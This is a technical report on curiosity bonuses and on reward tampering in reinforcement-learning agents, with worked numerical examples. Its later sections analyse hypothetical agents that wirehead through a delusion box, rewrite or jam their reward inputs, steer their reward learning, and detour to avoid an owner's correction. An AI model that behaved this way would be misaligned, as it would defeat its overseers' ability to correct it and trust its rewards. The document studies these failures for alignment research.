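From the third visit on, an agent rewarded for squared error always gets more from the coin than from the door. As with the robot that earned a reward for waiting, even a small reward at every step can add up to more than the reward for reaching the charger. If the designer multiplies the bonus by a weight β, then at γ = 0.99 the robot still prefers the coin for any β above 0.04.

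A better world model wouldn't help, because the forecast for the coin is already as good as it can be. Burda and colleagues point out that if the bonus is the *surprisal*, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened, then the average bonus under a perfect model equals the entropy of the event. This is 0.69 nats for a coin and 1.79 for a die (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The agent therefore seeks out the most random process it can find. This is called the *noisy-television problem*, after a thought experiment in which the agent gets stuck in front of a screen showing static. Events that are merely too complex for the model, or that depend on something the agent can't see, have the same effect.

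Burda and colleagues didn't notice the problem in their games, so they built a test for it. An agent started in a maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from a goal that gave a reward of 1. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The agent never found the goal when that was its only reward, but with a curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

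The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. Pathak's features did not prevent the slowdown because the agent controlled the television, so the network had to represent the change of picture to recognise that the agent had switched the channel. The experiment shows that this problem can occur, but one purpose-built maze with about three runs per setting is too little evidence to judge how common it is.

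### Fixed targets

Older methods reward novelty by counting visits, for instance with a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. This bonus falls to 0.1 on the 100th visit, for both the coin and the door. But camera images almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every count would be one.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a substitute for counting. They fill a network f with random weights and never train it. A second network f̂ learns to copy f's output on the images the agent has seen, and the bonus is the copying error:

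r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar. The agent no longer has to predict which side of the coin comes up. The coin produces only two images, and f always gives the same output for each, so f̂ soon learns to match both outputs and the bonus disappears.

The researchers compared this bonus with one based on the error in predicting the next observation, keeping the rest of the method the same. The table gives final scores on four Atari games where rewards are hard to find.

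| Game | No bonus | Forecasting error | Fixed random target | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did worse with the forecasting bonus than with no bonus. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because of an unintended version of the noisy television problem. The game occasionally repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next.

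A screen of static can still trap the agent when the target is fixed. The screen never repeats an image, so f̂ has to generalise to each new pattern, and its errors can stay high for a long time. Rare events also continue to attract the agent. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous states stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

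The bonus also did not produce long plans. To finish the first level, the agent must save two of its four keys for the last two doors, even though using them earlier brings immediate rewards. The agent did this only rarely, by chance.

### Paying for learning

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, had described the problem long before. He had earlier proposed rewarding an agent for wrong forecasts, and realised that it would concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. His solution was to reward improvement. A second network C estimates how large the world model's error will be in a given situation, and the reward is the fall in that estimate after an update:

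r = C_before − C_after

In the right-hand half of the table of visits, the door gives a reward of 0.75, then 0.19, then almost nothing. The coin gives zero from the start because the expected error is 0.25 before and after every toss. The total reward from one place is its initial error minus its final error, so no place can keep giving reward forever unless its error rises again.

Schmidhuber tested the idea in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than it did with random exploration.

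An agent can mistake noise for progress if it measures progress on the example it has just trained on. Suppose the coin comes up heads and the model raises its forecast from 0.5 to 0.75. Its error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.06, but its average error on future tosses rises from 0.25 to 0.31. The agent will measure progress after every toss and stay with the coin. Schmidhuber's network C avoids this if it learns slowly enough to average over many tosses.

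Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration in the presence of noise an open problem. It proposes a new reward for learning progress, inspired by evidence that people monitor their own progress as they explore.

If a skill takes long practice before forecasts improve, such a reward gives the agent nothing in the meantime, and the agent may give up. If a network forgets what it learned about the door while it trains elsewhere, the agent can also earn the reward again by relearning it.

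*Information gain* makes the same idea precise for an agent that keeps explicit probabilities. Let b be its belief before an observation, b′ its belief afterwards, and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The expected gain is

I = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

Suppose the robot thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. The first toss has an average surprisal of 0.56 nats, of which 0.22 is information about which coin it is and 0.35 is noise. As the robot becomes sure that the coin is fair, the information gain falls to zero while the average surprisal rises to 0.69. *Novelty or Surprise?* draws the same contrast using a television showing static.

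Large networks rarely keep explicit beliefs, so designers often use *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of forecasts across several models, as an approximation. MOPO subtracts this spread from the reward, but here the designer adds it. All the models eventually forecast 0.5 for the coin, so the bonus disappears. Mistakes that all the models share produce no disagreement, so the agent gets no bonus for going where it would discover them.

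### Fading or reshaping the bonus

A designer can also leave the bonus as it is and limit its influence, most directly by reducing its weight β over time. If β starts at 1 and halves every 1,000 episodes, the coin stops being worth more than the charger after about 4,600 episodes at γ = 0.99. But the bonus for unexplored corridors has also faded by then, so an agent that still hasn't found the charger has little to guide it.

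Another option is to turn the bonus into a potential. By the shaping theorem, the best policy is then the same as under the task reward alone. But without a task reward, every policy is equally good, so a purely curious agent would have no lasting reason to explore.

### Paying for predictability

Some designers reward the agent for *avoiding* surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, used the reward

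r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that a model fitted to the agent's experience in the current episode assigns to the new state. If ten images are equally likely, each yields log 0.1 = −2.3. In a dark room the image is always the same, so the reward approaches log 1 = 0, the highest possible.

This reward creates a loop even without errors in the data. Suppose a robot, by chance, spends nine of its first ten steps in the left-hand room and one in the right-hand room. If it estimates each room's probability from these counts, another step on the left earns log 0.9 = −0.11, and a step on the right earns log 0.1 = −2.3. Staying on the left raises that room's estimated probability further, so chance early on can determine where the robot spends the rest of the episode.

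Surprise minimisation works when the environment keeps producing surprising events unless the agent acts to prevent them. In Tetris, new pieces keep arriving and the board fills up unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly without losing, as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly unusual piles and got worse at the game. Surprise minimisation also taught agents to dodge fireballs in Doom and a simulated humanoid to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

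Berseth and colleagues measured how far this condition holds by comparing the entropy, or variety, of the states each agent visited with that of random play. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent reduced entropy by 11.9, while a novelty-seeking agent raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, the reduction was 2.9 and the increase was 17.2. The researchers expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, because an agent can keep those worlds predictable by doing very little.

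An agent may have to accept some surprise now to avoid more later. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and it could escape to a safe room through doors whose positions changed every episode. The surprise-minimising agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. With a count-based novelty bonus added, it learned to search for the doors, which increased surprise early on but greatly reduced it later. The two rewards can coexist because the novelty bonus compares a state with all of the agent's past experience, while the surprise reward depends only on the current episode.

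### The dark-room problem

The idea of minimising surprise comes partly from neuroscience. Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* holds that living things act to keep an upper bound on their surprise low. Critics object that an animal could do this by finding a dark room and staying there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

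Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. A dark room minimises H(s), the variety of sensations, but an organism minimises H(s|m), its average surprise given its own model m, which includes its body and what evolution built into it. If an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1%, each moment in the dark has a surprise of −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 in the light. That animal leaves the dark room, while some cave animals expect darkness and stay.

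The theorist Thornton objects that this makes the principle fit almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the picture, one does nothing, and one wanders off to look at a tartan flag. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and runs away. Friston answers that only one of these models has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Clark doubts that this identifies a single best creature, since many species share one woodland, and the three don't reach full agreement.

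Friston's reply is sound for expectations that experience can't overwrite. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives innate aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples. An agent that learns its expectations is less safe. If the animal's 1% estimate for darkness is based on 100 remembered moments, another 1,000 moments in the dark raise it to 91% and reduce the surprise of staying there to 0.09 nats.

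To prevent this, a designer has to hold some of the agent's expectations fixed, which amounts to giving it a goal. Berseth and colleagues did something close to this in Tetris by starting the agent's model with pictures of a desired board. The agent then arranged its pieces to match.

### Paying for certainty

An agent can also earn a reward for being sure. In a *partially observed* problem, the agent can't see the full state, so it keeps a belief b, a probability for each possible state. The ordinary expected reward is an average over those states, Σ b(s)r(s, a), which pays for certainty only if certainty helps the agent get something else. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, allow any function of the belief, such as

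ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

where |S| is the number of possible states. If the charger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, this reward is 0. It is 0.53 when the robot is 90% sure of one side and 1 when it is certain.

Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is a convex function of the belief, as most measures of certainty are, the value function is also convex. Existing planning methods therefore need only small changes to handle such rewards. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) covers rewards that change only gradually with the belief, including some that favour uncertainty.

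Designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what the agent will find. Araya-López and colleagues give this answer to the objection that information is always a means to something else. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) gives the example of rewarding an agent for every step on which its belief places a visitor in one location with a probability above some threshold. This suits a tracking task, but a robot rewarded at every step for knowing where the charger is might never drive there.

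A more basic weakness is that the formula rewards confidence whether or not the belief is true. This does little harm if the agent updates its beliefs with a correct model, because it is then right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Suppose, however, that the robot can consult either of two sensors and believes both are 80% accurate. One of them is, but the other is broken and always reads "left". After three readings from the broken sensor, the robot is 98.5% sure and earns a reward of 0.89. Three readings from the working sensor sometimes conflict, so the average reward is only 0.59. An agent that learns by trial and error which sensor to use will choose the broken one.

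An agent rewarded for information gain can't collect reward endlessly, because the gains add up to its initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. For two equally likely locations, this total is at most 0.69 nats. The reward resembles potential-based shaping, except that the agent keeps the reward for whatever certainty it ends with. It can therefore still be rewarded for gathering information it doesn't need.

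The designer also has to choose how much reward to give for each nat. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, derive a weight of 1 from Friston's theory, for problems in which the agent makes observations and then commits to an answer. On an 8 × 8 grid task, their agent succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one that planned equally far ahead using only the task reward.

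However, in three of the five environments where the weight was varied, the agent earned more reward with a weight of 0.5 than with a weight of 1. One of the three was a simple test in which the penalty for a wrong answer was only as large as the reward for a right one, and with a weight of 1 the agent gathered too much information.

The effect of a fixed weight also depends on the units of the task reward. One reading from an 80% accurate sensor is initially worth 0.19 nats. If the penalty for a reading is 0.1, the robot takes it even when the result is of no use for the task. Multiplying every task reward and penalty by ten leaves the task unchanged, but the penalty for a reading is now 1, so the robot skips it.

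Some theorists argue that an agent rewarded for knowledge would ignore a delusion box, a claim the next section examines.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models trained on problems with checkable answers often settle too early on a few ways of solving them, which has revived interest in curiosity bonuses. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses two. One is the *perplexity* of the model's own answer, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words it chose. Perplexity is 1.1 if every word had a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every word had a probability of 0.5. The other bonus is the variance among several value estimates for the same answer, a form of ensemble disagreement.

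The perplexity bonus rewards unusual correct answers more than routine ones, which preserves variety. It also penalises confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones.

A bonus for perplexity rewards surprise, and a language model can generate surprising text itself. It doesn't need an outside source of noise such as a television, because a string of random words has very high perplexity. Burda and colleagues warned in their large-scale study that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. The answer checker is the main protection here, provided that the bonus is too small to outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

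*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rewards novelty in the model's latent state. It averages the final-layer states over all the words of an answer to get a vector h, and compares this with the vectors of other answers to the same question:

bonus = hᵀΣ⁻¹h

The matrix Σ records which directions the answers already cover. Suppose nine answers have the vector (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), and Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of all the products hhᵀ. The first nine each get a bonus of 1/10, and the tenth gets 1/2. Random words are less of a problem here if many different strings of them produce similar latent states.

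The paper found that the bonus encouraged exploration effectively, which is the strongest positive result for language models so far. It doesn't settle how to encourage exploration where no checker exists without also encouraging reward hacking.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (November 2026) trains models on tasks without checkable answers, and optionally adds the latent-state bonus and another for usefulness, inspired by Schmidhuber's later work on compression. It rescales each bonus to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies it by 0.1.

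The rescaling keeps the bonus small, but it stops the bonus from fading on its own, as it did when the robot lost interest in the door. If the rescaling compares answers within one batch, the most unusual answer gets a positive bonus even when all the answers are nearly identical. An answer two standard deviations above the mean gains 0.2, which can't outweigh a full point for a correct solution but can change which of two closely scored essays comes out ahead.

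## Agents that can act on the inputs to their own reward

An agent rewarded for certainty prefers a broken sensor whose readings are always consistent, because its reward depends only on the readings it receives. A more capable agent could break a working sensor itself. Most of the theory on this problem concerns idealised agents that plan perfectly, so the arguments are precise, but it is unclear how far they apply to trained networks.

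### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a small program d for the box. The world produces an observation oᵉ, but the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

At first, d passes every input on unchanged. If the corridor robot rewrites d to turn every camera image into a picture of the charger, it will see the charger from anywhere in the corridor.

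Ring and Orseau compare four agents. Each starts with a probability for every possible environment, discards the environments its observations contradict, and plans perfectly with the rest. The agents differ in what they try to maximise and how they weigh the future.

The *reward-seeking* agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can make the box write 1, the highest reward there is. Let p be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box earns at least p per step. Not using it earns at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The box is therefore the better choice once

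p > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent uses the box when it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. With r̄ = 0.9, it has to be 91% sure.

The *goal-seeking* agent receives a single reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. If the charger is three moves away, actually going there is worth 1/8. A single fake image is worth 1/2 if the box exists, so the agent tries the box when p, the probability that the box exists, exceeds 25%.

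The *prediction-seeking* agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly forecasts its next observation. An ideal learner makes about −log₂ q wrong forecasts before it can predict an environment to which it initially assigned probability q. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/16 to there being some kind of box that lets it control what it observes, and 1/1024 to the particular world it is in. It then needs about four mistakes to become confident that the box exists, but about ten to learn the world. After the fourth mistake, it sets the box to show something predictable and keeps earning reward for easy forecasts, as it would in a dark room.

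The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many environments as it can. Suppose it assigns a total probability of 1/2 to eight equally likely worlds, each with a box that can replace what the agent observes. If the box shows a constant image, all eight worlds look the same, and the total probability of the environments it hasn't ruled out can't fall below 1/2. If the agent observes the real world instead, it can reduce that total to 1/16, so it has a reason to leave the box alone.

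Ring and Orseau present these claims as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident of the box. Their argument is least complete for the knowledge-seeking agent. It covers only a version that already knows its true environment, and its conclusion is only that this version won't use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave the same way, but they don't prove it.

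The knowledge-seeking agent may also be drawn to random noise. Every environment in this framework is a deterministic program, so the results of coin tosses count as facts about which program is running, and each toss rules out half of the remaining possibilities. An agent that avoids the delusion box because it seeks such facts could still watch the noisy television indefinitely.

Ring and Orseau's second set of arguments suggests that an agent that deludes itself is not necessarily harmless. In these arguments, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent whose delusion box always sets its reward to 1 can then lose reward only if something changes its program, so it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The argument covers a simplified case with two possible programs and an agent that knows its environment. The reward-seeking agent can still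 defend itself because it falsifies only its reward and sees everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world to achieve their goals.

### Three targets for tampering

The delusion box changes only what the agent observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from other ways an agent could interfere with its reward, and uses the term *reward tampering* for what this report calls wireheading.

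| Target | What the corridor robot might do | Example from Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function, the program that computes the reward | Rewrite the program so that every cell pays 1 | A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score |
| The feedback that trains the reward function | Avoid the owner who would correct it | An agent that receives wireless updates writes its own update, which always pays the maximum |
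| The inputs to the reward function | Hold the battery gauge at "full" | A self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived, and stops driving |

The Mario bug is real, but the agent that exploits it is hypothetical, as are the other two examples. The robot that keeps touching its charger for the bonus is different, because it exploits a badly written reward without tampering with any of the three.

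Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. If there is no such path, making the agent more intelligent doesn't create the incentive. A diagram can prove that a design lacks an incentive, but it can't prove that a design has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

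Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. At every step, its reward is

θ_D × (diamonds in the area) + θ_R × (rocks in the area)

The designers want the agent to receive θ_D = 1 for each diamond it brings in and θ_R = −1 for each rock, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects both parameters. The agent can also flip them by stepping on two switches. Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks. An agent that accepts the correction and brings in only the diamond earns 1 per step. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both parameters to 1, brings in everything and earns 3 per step, although the intended reward would be 1 − 2 = −1.

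### Judging plans by the current reward function

An ordinary agent values a future state by the reward it will receive there, from whatever reward program is running by then. One remedy is to use a *current-reward-function* agent, which scores every future state with the reward program it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own code.

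Suppose the corridor robot is in the first cell and can spend one step rewriting its reward program so that every later step gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, an ordinary agent values the rewrite at 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 and driving to the charger at 0.81, so it chooses the rewrite. If the robot instead judges both options by its current program, which rewards only reaching the charger, it values the rewrite at 0 because it would have no reason to go to the charger afterward. It therefore drives to the charger.

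The same reasoning can make the robot resist correction. Suppose its owner stands in the corridor and will change the robot's goal from the charger to a parking bay if they meet. Judged by its current program, the robot would lose the whole 0.81 by meeting the owner, so it will take a detour that is one step longer and worth 0.73. In the grid, an agent that reasons like this avoids the user and collects rocks.

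Everitt and colleagues describe a second version that plans as if it would follow its current program to the end, even though it won't. Meeting the owner therefore doesn't affect its plan, so the robot takes the shortest route and accepts the new goal when it comes. In the grid, this agent neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it collects diamonds as intended. The drawback is that it doesn't protect its program from accidents or prepare for changes it could foresee. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may produce this second version, because its target uses the value of the best action in the next state, whatever the agent will actually do.

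The guarantee also requires that the program score states of the world and affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition fails if, for example, other agents can read the program. The robot may then have an incentive to rewrite it so that they expect the robot to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully meet these conditions.

Current-reward-function planning, in which an agent scores possible futures with its present reward function, doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with that function's inputs. If the function reads a robot's battery gauge, it gives the highest reward to a future in which the robot's arm is holding the gauge at "full".

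### Scoring the agent's model of the world

Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a world model from its actions and observations. The agent then applies its *utility function*, which scores how good a situation is, to the state of the world according to that model, rather than directly to its inputs. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting happily in the kitchen, and a film of happy dogs wouldn't change that belief.

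A robot built this way would estimate its battery charge from everything it knows. If its model includes the effect of its arm on the gauge, holding the gauge at "full" wouldn't raise the estimate.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent can observe a switch that takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays put. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the switch's current position. If it watches the switch, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to control what it sees, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent does not use the box because it needs accurate information to score well.

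Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it places no value on continuing to observe. He also describes his demonstration as two examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

The more serious objection is that the model has to be accurate about cases where the robot's gauge and its battery differ. During normal training, the two always rise and fall together, so a simple model may use one variable for both. It would then predict that holding the gauge at "full" charges the battery. Planning makes this worse because an agent that searches for high-scoring futures, like a policy trained in imagination, tends to find the ones its model gets wrong.

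Even with an accurate model, an agent can misidentify what its utility function refers to. The designer must write the function before the agent has learned its model, so the function starts with a description, such as "the charge in the battery", and the agent later matches it to something in the model. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. Matching it to the wrong variable would probably be worse, because the agent would pursue that variable confidently.

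Everitt and colleagues add that a reward function can stop matching the way an agent represents its beliefs. Suppose an agent represents 90% confidence that the charger is on the left as (0.9, 0.1), and after more training represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would now reward the opposite of what it did before. They show that a suitably designed agent has no incentive to cause such changes itself. But this approach solves input tampering only if the reward function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done, and if some observations eventually reveal the truth.

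### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that assumes people have a true utility function and treats each reward as evidence about what that function is. People can then steer the agent with rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, without having to write down what they want.

Having an agent treat reward as evidence about which outcomes are valuable doesn't by itself prevent tampering, because the agent can fake the evidence. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1. Only the second hypothesis allows a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes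 certain of it and values the loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

Their solution is a constraint on actions. For each state s, the agent makes two predictions about the reward r. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r, and C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of the state is r, given what the agent believes about people's wishes. The agent may take an action only if

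B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, B gives that reward a probability of 100% and C gives it 1/3, so the action is forbidden. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it is worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers not to lose.

Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the agent values actions by their effects on the world, weighted by its current beliefs about what people want. It can still learn, since an honest loss followed by a reward of −1 would show that the first hypothesis is true. But it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a particular direction. The designer therefore doesn't need to list the forbidden kinds of tampering, which would be very hard.

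In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. For the constrained agent, under most settings, the constraint permitted only actions that left the sensor accurate. But it doesn't forbid all tampering. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because it shows exactly the reward the agent expected, though the agent gains nothing from it.

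Both sides of the test are also the agent's own predictions. If the agent doesn't foresee that an action will jam its sensor, B is wrong and the action passes the test. The designer must also make B and C agree wherever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this in general and how close the match needs to be. Their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, not an agent that learns over years.

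### Learning a reward that the agent can steer

Faking evidence is an extreme case. An agent can also bias what it learns by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while already acting to maximise it. Their example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. A child who adopts the banker's goal can expect a reward of 10, and one who adopts the doctor's goal can expect 1. If p is the probability of ending up with the banker's goal, the child's expected reward is

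10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

The child would therefore give up as much as 9 in reward to move p from 0 to 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever goal is right.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by the banker's goal | 9 | 10 |
| Reward by the doctor's goal | 0 | 1 |
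| Reward by the goal the child adopts | **9** | **1** |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father would be better by either goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change what it expects to learn. They prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to a sure loss like the child's.

Another experiment trained Q-learning agents on a small grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1, money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if the agent asked which goal to pursue. The agent's learned values reflected this, but it gave the two goals equal weight as long as it asked nobody. It therefore avoided both parents and took the money, for an apparent reward of 4.9. Under the doctor goal, it earned −0.1, while going straight to the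 stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

A learning process can be fair on average and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals for white and black, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

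The stronger condition is that learning should be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues give a general way to achieve this. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write it itself. If the agent must instead maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on, writing its own note doesn't change what it should maximise.

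This repair worked on the grid. The designers defined the right goal as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When each parent's answer was an independent coin toss, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and scored 2.45 against that goal. The repaired agent walked further to ask the mother and scored 5.0.

The repair requires an agent that can predict what would have happened in an imagined world. It also makes people's real instructions less binding, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent may ignore a correction that nobody would have made in that world. Armstrong and colleagues concede that the learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can change it while the agent is running. It is therefore hard to build an agent that people can redirect when they change their minds but can't steer off course by accident.

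### Whether trained agents pursue reward

All these remedies assume an agent that tries to maximise its reward, or some other score the designer has specified. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would tamper with how its reward is provided. They analyse an idealised agent that must infer its goal from its observations. If people send a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

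The corridor robot, for instance, could believe that its reward depends on its battery's charge or on the gauge reading. Every normal trip fits both hypotheses equally well, so these trips don't change their probabilities. Suppose the robot gives the gauge hypothesis a probability of 10%. Holding the gauge at "full" forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if that hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false, so tampering is worth 1.0 on average. Driving to the charger is worth 0.81 under either hypothesis, so the robot tampers. The result confirms the gauge hypothesis because the robot's reward really does come through the gauge.

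Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained with reward need not want reward or even represent it. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. If a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. The agent may later work out what the button does. But if it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button, because it would see that doing so would change its habits and it would stop putting rubbish away.

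Turner also answers the argument that training selects for seeking reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things. The theorems showing that reinforcement learning finds the best policy require the agent to try every action, and real agents don't. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to tamper in each episode, the chance that it tries at least once in 100,000 episodes is only about 10%. Turner concedes that pressing the reward button early would reinforce further pressing, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what the button does.

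Steven Byrnes has similarly complained that even experts talk loosely as if reinforcement learners planned to maximise future reward. In his model of the brain, described earlier, a person acts on learned forecasts attached to thoughts, such as the thought of fetching a sweater. Someone can therefore know that a drug would be intensely rewarding yet feel no desire for it, because the thought of taking it has never been followed by that reward.

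The two sides are partly talking about different agents. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward and the model for Ring and Orseau's agents, would wirehead, but doubts that real training leads towards anything like it. In a 2023 note, Turner also limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without a world model. That limit matters because an agent that trains in imagination can learn to tamper without first trying it in the real world. If its world model predicts that holding the gauge brings reward, imagined episodes can reinforce the plan before the robot moves its arm.

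The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes the objection that *meta-learning* makes Turner's thesis fail even within its stated limits. A network with memory, trained on thousands of different mazes, can learn a general procedure for mastering a new one. If only the reward shows which exit is right, that procedure has to track reward and seek more of it. Turner acknowledges a version of this, that varied training might reinforce thoughts about reward because reward is what all the tasks have in common.

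Turner's essay mentions a further difficulty with language models but does not analyse it. These models have been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "the grader will like this" can therefore be present from the first step of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen it whenever it comes before a high score.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. This suggests a way to test the disagreement, because the two accounts predict different behaviour whenever an experiment separates things that occurred together in training, such as reward and task completion.

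| Test | An agent that pursues reward | An agent that acts on other learned values |
|---|---|---|
| It can have the reward or complete the task, but not both | Takes the reward | Completes the task |
| It learns of a reward button that it has never pressed | Presses it | Leaves it alone or guards it |
| It learns that a different outcome now brings the reward | Switches at once | Carries on until training changes its habits |

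The agent has to learn about the button without pressing it during training. If it had pressed the button in training, later presses could be a reinforced habit, which both accounts predict. The agent also has to be capable enough to use what it learns, because failing to press a button it doesn't understand isn't evidence about its values.

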